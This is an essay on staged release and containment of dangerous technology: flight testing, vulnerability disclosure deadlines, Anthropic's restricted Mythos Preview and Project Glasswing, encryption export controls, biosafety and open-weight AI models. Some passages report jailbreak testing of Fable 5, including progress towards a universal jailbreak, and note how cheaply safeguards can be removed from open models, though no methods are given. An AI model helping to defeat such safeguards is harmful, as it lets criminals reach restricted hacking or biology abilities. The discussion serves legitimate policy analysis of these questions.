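An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres in which it can fly safely. O'Connor, a former US Air Force flight test engineer, explains in an essay for *Breaking Defense* that testers begin in the middle of the envelope, where they trust their calculations most. After taxi tests, the first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. Later flights go faster or higher, one step at a time, and the results determine the limits that ordinary pilots must obey.

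Engineers raise the speed in small steps partly because of flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing off. At each speed, they make the aircraft vibrate and measure how quickly the vibration dies away. If it takes longer to die away as the speed rises, they can estimate the speed at which it would start to grow, and stop well below that speed.

Testers also have to act on the warning signs they find. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a take-off test in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. G650s had rolled unexpectedly in two earlier test flights. US investigators found that Gulfstream had not examined those incidents properly and had kept trying to meet a target take-off speed that was too low.

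O'Connor wants AI developers to define an operating envelope for each system and expand it gradually through testing. He concedes that a model's envelope has many more dimensions than an aircraft's and that the same input can produce different outputs. Models also lack a measurable scale like airspeed, along which danger usually increases. A developer can raise the number of users in steps, but a thousand cautious users may never type the dangerous request that the next user types.

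### Telling the maker first

In software security, researchers release information about flaws in stages. A researcher who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the software's maker, which writes a repair, known as a patch. The researcher publishes the details later. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, gives the people who can fix a flaw a head start over those who would exploit it.

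The best-known disclosure deadline is the 90 days set by Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Its researchers had previously let software makers choose the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019). With the deadline, the team published a flaw after 90 days whether or not a patch existed, though a maker that promised a patch within the next 14 days could get an extension. If attackers were already using the flaw, the maker had seven days.

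In 2021 Project Zero gave makers an incentive to finish patches early (Willis, 2021). If a patch arrived before the deadline, the team would wait another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. The team extended the deadline for only 10 of 2,103 flaws, including the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which it kept private for 216 days.

Publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. Project Zero argues that it usually reveals only one part of a working attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find other flaws. But in 2012 Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş studied data from 11 million computers and found that attacks on a flaw could increase as much as 100,000-fold after it became public.

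### Whether deadlines speed up patches

A 2010 study of patch dates by the economist Ashish Arora and three colleagues found that once a flaw became public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. The study was observational, and it measured the effect of publication more directly than the effect of a deadline.

Project Zero's own figures suggest that makers work to the deadline. Between February 2015 and July 2025, they fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days. They fixed another 238 during the 14-day extension, and the team published the remaining 60 without a patch. One company became 40% faster at fixing flaws over seven years. But there was no comparison group without a deadline, and companies had other reasons to improve their security.

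Changing the terms of a disclosure deadline may matter less than having one. In 2020, Google's Project Zero tried keeping every security flaw private for the full 90 days, even if the patch came early, to reward software makers who patched quickly by giving their users more time to update. Vumetric's *Google Project Zero Cuts Bug Disclosure Timeline to a 30-Day Grace Period* (2021) reports no significant change in how quickly flaws were patched.

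A patch also has to reach users. The maker of a phone chip may fix a flaw months before phone companies include the fix in their updates. To shorten this delay, Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would reveal within about a week which product had a flaw, without saying what the flaw was.

AI has since undermined the assumption that a reported flaw will stay secret. In 2017 Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that at least 15% of flaws are rediscovered independently within a year, though researchers at RAND put the figure nearer 6%. At a steady rate of 15% a year, the chance that someone else finds a flaw during a 90-day wait is about 4%. If AI made rediscovery ten times as frequent, the chance would rise to 33%, and shortening the wait to 30 days would lower it to about 13%.

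In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) called Project Zero's old timetable "clearly insufficient" and announced a new policy. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details for another 30 days protects few people.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The change applies to flaws reported from January 2027. Anthropic kept the seven-day deadline for flaws already being exploited and will negotiate longer deadlines when a repair affects critical infrastructure, according to 凤凰网科技.

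### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text in fairly convincing prose. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

Between releases, OpenAI shared the model with outside researchers. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes a Cornell University survey in which people rated the credibility of text from the full model at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest version. OpenAI also looked for misuse and found no strong evidence of it.

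In August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. Little harm followed that release either. GPT-2 may have been less dangerous than OpenAI feared, so the episode doesn't show that staged release prevented harm. The delay did give researchers nine months to study how people respond to machine-written text and to build tools for detecting it.

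### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

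Anthropic gave the model to a group of launch partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. These organisations were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use and promised to report what it learned within 90 days.

Anthropic's 22 May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version.

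Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 projects and rated 6,202 serious. Human reviewers checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A typical serious flaw took two weeks to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

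The backlog then grew. By October Anthropic had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed only about 6,000 (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, with only 217 marked as fixed (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). Maintainers of the file-transfer tool curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service and rated six others as minor.

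The ledger probably understates how many flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later figure of 629 confirmed patches among 5,087 open-source flaws. Neither count includes most of the flaws that partners fixed in their own products.

VulnCheck, which sells security data, also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, and argues that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

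### One model in two versions

On 9 June Anthropic began offering one new model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but when separate AI systems detected a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or copying the model's abilities, an older and weaker model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, though some of the blocked requests were harmless. Mythos 5, which didn't have the hacking restrictions, was available to vetted defenders.

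OpenAI was already vetting security researchers for access to a less restricted version of GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore sell a model widely without giving every customer its most dangerous abilities.

The public version still contains those abilities, so anyone who gets past its safeguards has something close to the restricted one. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards for a broad range of requests, but Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test.

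The American government forced both versions offline three days after the launch. Anthropic replied that the reported jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The two months of restricted access to Mythos Preview could not have settled this dispute, because trusted defenders have little reason to attack a model's safeguards. Their work with a model can show how useful it is, but reveals much less about how criminals will misuse it.

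Since October Anthropic has sorted vetted users into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Investigating attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Organisations | 75 |
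| Specialized | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Applicants must prove their identity and describe their work. The higher tiers also require evidence of experience, background checks and stronger account security. Anthropic normally keeps records of use to look for abuse, and reviews applications for the top tier with the American government.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

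Utah has introduced medical AI in stages. Earlier in 2026 it let software from Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians would check the first 250 patients' renewals as they happened and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, describes a stricter rule, with 250 checks for each class of drug and random checks of about 10% after that. Checking by class matters because a mixed group of 250 patients might include few who take a particular kind of drug.

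Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the software generally agreed with the physicians. But the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state began an independent review. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) calls the programme a "flawed regulatory playbook" and urges caution about extending it.

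Suppose a similar pilot let software issue new prescriptions for acne creams. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the software's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a random sample of 20 decisions a week.

If an error has probability p, the chance that n checks reveal it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, or one minus the chance of a clean result. The table assumes one prescription per patient:

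| Stage | Cases checked | Chance of seeing a 1-in-50 error | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in advance | 100 | 87% | 10% |
| Review afterwards | 400 | More than 99.9% | 33% |
| One weekly sample | 20 | 33% | 2% |
| A year of weekly samples | 1,040 | Almost 100% | 65% |

The first two stages together would almost certainly reveal the common error but would have a 61% chance of missing the rarer one. At 20 checks a week, physicians would need almost three years to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer error in the samples.

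These figures assume that physicians recognise every mistake. If they noticed only half, the chance of catching the rarer error among the first 500 patients would fall from 39% to 22%. The timing of the review also affects whether an error can harm patients. An error rate of 1 in 50 would produce about two bad prescriptions in the first stage, which a physician could stop, and about eight in the second, which patients would receive before anyone reviewed them.

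Accepting this uncertainty would be sensible for acne creams, since most mistakes would be mild and a doctor could correct them. A pilot for drugs with deadly side effects would need far more checks before the rules loosened. In either case, the number of patients is a weak condition on its own for moving to the next stage, because the pilot would reach its 500th patient however many mistakes the software made. The rules should also state how many mistakes would stop the pilot or send it back a stage.

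### A capability has no patch

Once users have installed a patch, it no longer matters much who knows about the flaw. There is no comparable fix for a model's general ability to find flaws. Restricting the model gives defenders time to fix existing software, but programmers will keep writing software with new flaws.

The head start is most useful when defenders can use the same model to protect themselves, as in cybersecurity. It is less useful in biology, because a model might help someone design a dangerous virus in weeks, while a vaccine could take many months to develop and distribute even with the model's help.

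Competitors limit how long the head start lasts. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. Anthropic expected Mythos Preview's first scans to yield nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws. Even if maintainers had produced all of the first 75 patches in the 45 days after the April launch, they would need more than six years to fix the rest at that pace, and would have to work about ten times faster to finish within eight months. The early pace was probably misleadingly slow because many reports were new, but the later backlog suggests that finding flaws earlier will not help much without more people to fix them.

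A restricted release also lacks the feature that makes vulnerability disclosure effective, a deadline set by someone other than the maker. Anthropic said it would release models of this class once its safeguards were strong enough, and it decided for itself when they were. Fable 5 came out 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced, before the usual 90-day disclosure deadline had passed for flaws reported at the launch. A company could also keep a model restricted for longer than safety required, because scarce access is valuable.

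### Choosing the favoured partners

Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports early with organisations that a flaw affects, unless they are responsible for fixing it. It has found that such sharing leads to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Some of these problems occurred with Spectre and Meltdown. Large technology companies knew about the flaws for months while many smaller cloud providers did not, and press speculation forced publication almost a week early, in January 2018.

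Anthropic had to choose which organisations would get access to Mythos Preview first. Its first partners included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which could use the model to gain an advantage over competitors that lacked it. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying for access.

When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, it favoured those whose software could expose huge numbers of people to an attack. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a reasonable way to use limited places, but it leaves out many hospitals, schools and small companies. Although these benefit when their suppliers fix shared software, they have to find flaws in their own systems with weaker tools.

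Government officials may make the choice instead. After the June shutdown, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. Officials can use intelligence that a company lacks, but may favour domestic firms or political allies. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that some European lawmakers saw Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

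Anthropic's published tiers improve on private lobbying, because applicants can see what evidence they need and rejected ones can reapply after seven days. But the company can still narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals from organisations refused access, and set aside some places for volunteer maintainers and small hospitals that can't afford to lobby.

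## Open weights and the control of publication

Limited releases and recalls both depend on someone keeping control of the product. Regulators can ground every aircraft of a type because they know who owns each one, and a drug company can recall a batch because it knows where the batch went. A published model can't be recalled this way because nobody has a list of everyone who has copied it.

Giving a model's weights only to approved people is not much safer than publishing them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum, and copies kept spreading after Meta asked websites to remove them.

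Publishing weights therefore resembles publishing a scientific discovery more than selling a product. Governments and scientists have tried to control the spread of dangerous knowledge before, most notably in cryptography and biology.

### Encryption as a munition

Cryptography in the United States was almost entirely military until the 1970s. Then IBM developed a commercial cipher, which the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on research and publication. An expert committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the agency their papers, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000). Whitfield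 Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography and was a critic of the controls.

The government had more success with exports. It classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and companies that sold through dealers often didn't know who the final customer was. Officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get a similar product elsewhere.

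In 1992 the government agreed to approve some products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all:

2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion

2⁵⁶ ≈ 72,000 trillion

A personal computer could then crack a 40-bit key in about a month. At the same speed, trying every 56-bit DES key would have taken more than 5,000 years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a purpose-built machine to find a DES key in less than three days. Limits on key length went out of date quickly, and limits on training computation may too.

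Controlling free software was harder still. Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program whose keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. In June 1991 it appeared on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. A federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann, who said he had not posted it. MIT Press then published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan, and the government did not try to stop it. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in January 1996 and would not say why, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996).

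The controls also weakened security inside the United States, where strong encryption was legal. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for Americans was expensive and would have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption to everyone, and European and Asian competitors gained a chance to win customers who cared about security.

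In 1996 a National Research Council panel concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Most of its 16 members had security clearances, and many had worked in government. That year US officials moved most encryption exports from the munitions rules to the Commerce Department's civilian rules. In January 2000 they allowed most retail products to be exported after a single review, and let programmers post open-source encryption online if they notified the government. The European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners that June, and the United States followed with similar changes in July.

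Vermeer's view that the controls failed fits the 1990s, but Diffie and Landau think the policy succeeded for the previous forty years, when few organisations made encryption equipment and few civilians wanted it. The internet then created millions of customers for it, and open-source programmers around the world could add strong encryption to American software after it had left the country. As in the earlier period, only a few companies can train the best AI models, but the finished weights can spread as easily as PGP did.

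### Code as speech

The encryption controls also faced a constitutional challenge. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials said he needed one for the program, for his academic paper and for a set of instructions in English. They exempted the paper only after he sued in 1995.

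In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas much as economists use graphs. The First Amendment therefore limited the government's power to require a licence before publication. The export rules let officials refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court.

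The judges called their ruling narrow and did not decide whether the First Amendment protects object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The dissenting judge argued that most people want encryption code for what it does, and saw the export rules as a general law about a tool.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999), but the government then relaxed its rules and the rehearing never happened. In 2002, a government lawyer told a lower court that officials would not enforce several of the remaining provisions, according to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), Bernstein's announcement on cr.yp.to that the case had ended. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, did hold that the First Amendment protects source code, as Information Security News reported.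 The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

Model weights are further from ordinary speech than Snuffle was, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. An essay in the legal publication Lawfare argues on this ground that the protection for source code should not extend to weights. Another Lawfare essay replies that language models have a clear claim to be pure speech, given what developers make them from. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question open but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme anyway. The *Bernstein* opinion suggests that these protections would be specific grounds for refusal, a firm deadline and prompt access to a court. They would also address many of the complaints about the secret export order against Anthropic.

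### Weaknesses that outlasted the rules

In the 1990s, engineers built weak "export-grade" modes into the protocols that browsers and websites use to agree on encryption. Many websites still accepted these modes fifteen years after the government had relaxed its export rules. Researchers then disclosed three attacks, FREAK, Logjam and DROWN, that used the old modes to break into traffic that should have been secure, according to Threatpost. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, a presentation by the researchers who found Logjam, reported that in April 2015, 8.4% of the million most popular websites that offered encrypted connections still supported the mode it exploited. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) concluded that the export rules had directly harmed people using modern encryption.

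The NSA gained years in which much of the world's traffic was easier to read, though outsiders can't measure how much that intelligence was worth. The later damage shows that when rules make developers weaken a product for some users, everyone may end up relying on the weak version for protection. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) argues that current export rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may also be increasing the danger.

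### Asilomar and the bird flu papers

Biologists have relied more on controlling experiments than on controlling what people publish about them. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists sorted genetic engineering experiments by estimated risk and matched each group to a degree of containment. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

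The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Scientists who broke them could lose their grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without his university's approval, and the NIH withdrew some of his funding. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, though many said they would.

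The NIH began relaxing the guidelines within a few years, as laboratories did more of these experiments without causing any known outbreak. That record can't show whether containment prevented a disaster or the danger was small from the start. The agreement also couldn't stop governments that wanted weapons. The Soviet Union sent scientists to Asilomar while it was setting up a secret programme to apply genetic engineering to germ warfare.

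In 2011 a dispute arose over whether to publish two studies of H5N1 bird flu in full. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In December an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the results without the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

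In March 2012 the board reversed itself after seeing revised papers and hearing more about their value for spotting dangerous strains in nature. It supported Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Officials had also failed to find a practical way to give the full methods only to scientists who needed them. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference, and journal reviewers had read both papers. The Dutch government made Fouchier get an export licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence. Both papers appeared in full by June.

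By the time a paper reaches a journal, many people already know what is in it, so American officials turned to funding. In 2012 they introduced a policy for reviewing research that could easily be misused. In 2014 they paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and in 2017 they replaced the pause with a new review process. A broader policy was due to take effect in May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a policy to replace it, but the deadline passed that September without one.

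Funding rules work because most academic biologists depend on grants. Such rules offer little control over frontier AI, which companies develop with their own money, though a government could attach similar conditions to public computing grants or its own purchases.

### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Laboratories now work at one of four biosafety levels, set out in a manual from the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each level adds precautions to the one below, from hand-washing and closed doors to airtight suits and filtered exhaust air. Anthropic borrowed the idea in September 2023 for its AI Safety Levels (ASL), which match a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards:

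| Level | Biosafety: typical microbes | Anthropic's 2023 version: typical models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless to healthy adults | No meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Cause treatable or moderate disease, such as salmonella | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help beyond a search engine |
| 3 | Can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as tuberculosis | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show some ability to act autonomously |
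| 4 | Often deadly and untreatable, such as Ebola | Not yet defined |

Anthropic first applied its third safety level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The level required filters against misuse and stronger protection against theft of the weights. A developer that published such a model's weights could not meet this standard, since anyone could download them and run the model without the filters.

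Biologists usually know how dangerous a microbe is before they bring it into the building, whereas AI developers find out what a model can do by testing it after making it. Outside experts also write the biosafety manual, but Anthropic wrote its own safety levels and decides which one a model needs.

Biological containment often fails, but the consequences are seldom serious. Richard Henkel and two colleagues at the CDC counted 727 reports of dangerous microbes and toxins being lost or released in the United States between 2004 and 2010. Eleven workers became infected, and none of them infected anyone else. These figures depend on laboratories reporting their own mistakes.

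Accidents with pathogens have infected and killed people. In 1978 smallpox from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked in the same building. In 1979 anthrax from a Soviet weapons plant killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. In late 2003 a scientist in Taiwan caught SARS while cleaning up a spill in a laboratory of the highest biosafety level. Months later, researchers in Beijing were infected after colleagues handled virus they wrongly believed they had killed. The disease spread to seven other people, one of whom died.

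Health officials ended the Beijing outbreak by tracing and isolating contacts. AI developers have no comparable way to contain stolen or published weights, so the same rate of accidents would be harder to tolerate with dangerous models.

### When publication helps defenders

When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, its critics borrowed the software security argument that publishing a weakness mostly helps defenders, because attackers will find it anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) argues that whether publication mostly helps defenders depends on the field.

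On the attackers' side, they ask whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication helps most in what they call a Goldilocks zone, among people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but could not have made it themselves. On the defenders' side, the benefit depends on whether a fix exists, how many people will work on it, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere. Their examples differ mainly in the fix:

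| Published knowledge | Possible fix | What makes it easy or hard |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | A patch, often within weeks | Many programs update themselves over the internet |
| How to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key | New locks | Someone has to visit every building |
| How to make a new virus | A vaccine | Some viruses, such as HIV, have none |
| How to enrich uranium | None | A centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker |
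| How to imitate a voice | Stop relying on voices to identify people | The habit is old and useful |

The last example comes from a real fraud, in which criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to exploit social habits like this one more often than software flaws, and tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Publishing a detector doesn't always solve the problem. Tests of Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector trained on many of them.

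Releasing a model's weights widens the Goldilocks zone, because weights help anyone who can run them, while a research paper mostly helps people with the skill and money to train a model themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe don't count the economic and scientific benefits of openness, so their conclusion is only one consideration in deciding whether to release a model.

By this reasoning, publishing a strong hacking model should be less harmful than publishing an equally strong biology model, because fixes are easiest in software. But this assumes that maintainers can keep up with the fixes, which the Project Glasswing backlog puts in doubt.

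Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They write that researchers should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is good advice for a community that can agree on norms, as biologists did before Asilomar, but it is less useful to a government that controls only its own companies. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Most of the capable open models are Chinese, so an American ban on open-weight releases might delay the spread of an ability by only months. That delay would be worthwhile if defenders used the time well.

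### Current rules

*The Open-Weight Paradox* describes an export rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, that covered the weights of some advanced closed models but excluded published weights. The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have reduced its scope. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and its AI plan that July encouraged open models.

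The export order of June 2026 applied to Anthropic's hosted models, which the company shut down for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help with open models if officials apply them at the right points.

American officials have also considered acting against Chinese open models, which some officials allege were made by copying American ones through distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", Lawfare reported. By mid-October the government had neither banned the models nor put their makers on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A bill advancing in Congress would instead promote American open models and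 publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026).

The EU's AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, though they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the risks whether or not the weights are open. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so the people most likely to make an open model dangerous will usually fall below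 the threshold.

China published draft export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's list, 23 of them related to AI, and ban exports of 14 of them, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The banned items include core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. Companies would need a licence to export the others. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover models deployed overseas if they contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' access to a model through a programming interface. The American order against Anthropic, by contrast, treated such access as an export.

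The Chinese draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The exemption reflects the lesson of PGP, that a government can't recall what people have already copied. It also gives companies some reason to publish before the final list takes effect.

### Arguments over openness

In July 2026, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, urged the American government not to restrict open weights prematurely. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), they argue that open models lower prices, let organisations keep their data on their own machines, and prevent a few providers from becoming single points of failure. They also argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Some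 signatories have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, but OpenAI earns most of its money from closed ones. The signatories admit that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse.

Open weights also help independent researchers, who can examine a model's internal workings, repeat one another's experiments and test a version that won't change without notice. The developer of a hosted model can refuse all of this. Just Security adds that ending American work on open models would push governments, universities and start-ups towards Chinese ones, because most of them can't afford to train their own.

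These are strong arguments against a general ban. They are weaker for a model that would help a novice make a dangerous virus, because competition and scrutiny do not produce a vaccine. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that governments should not ban open models, but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. Developers of open-weight models have to do this before release, and their safeguards have to keep working after other people modify the model.

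Asilomar's weakened bacteria suggest one way to do this. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from a small model's training data, so that the model never learned the material. The protection withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text, far more than it took to undo safeguards that developers add after training. But the model could still use dangerous information that someone put in its prompt. The method also suits biology better than hacking, where attackers need largely the same knowledge that programmers need to write secure software.

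## Monitoring, incident reports and recalls after release

A drug company or car maker can warn customers about a fault, repair it or recall the product, which a developer can't do once it has published a model's weights. Because even careful tests miss some problems, drug and car regulators keep collecting evidence of harm after products go on sale, a practice known as post-market surveillance.

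### Harms that trials miss

Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. If a side effect appears in none of 1,000 patients, it could still affect about 1 patient in 330, by the 3/n rule. Trials this short also can't reveal harm that takes years to develop.

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. They counted 3 withdrawals for safety reasons, 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's strongest kind) and 59 public safety notices. These affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%. The first event typically came 4.2 years after approval.

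Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to a review deadline, which fits Carpenter's earlier finding about deadlines. They were 2.2 times as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early evidence for serious diseases. Of 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020, 36 later needed new warnings or other safety action, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*.

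These figures count only the problems that the FDA noticed and acted on. They also show that withdrawal is rare, since in most cases the agency warned doctors and left the drug on sale.

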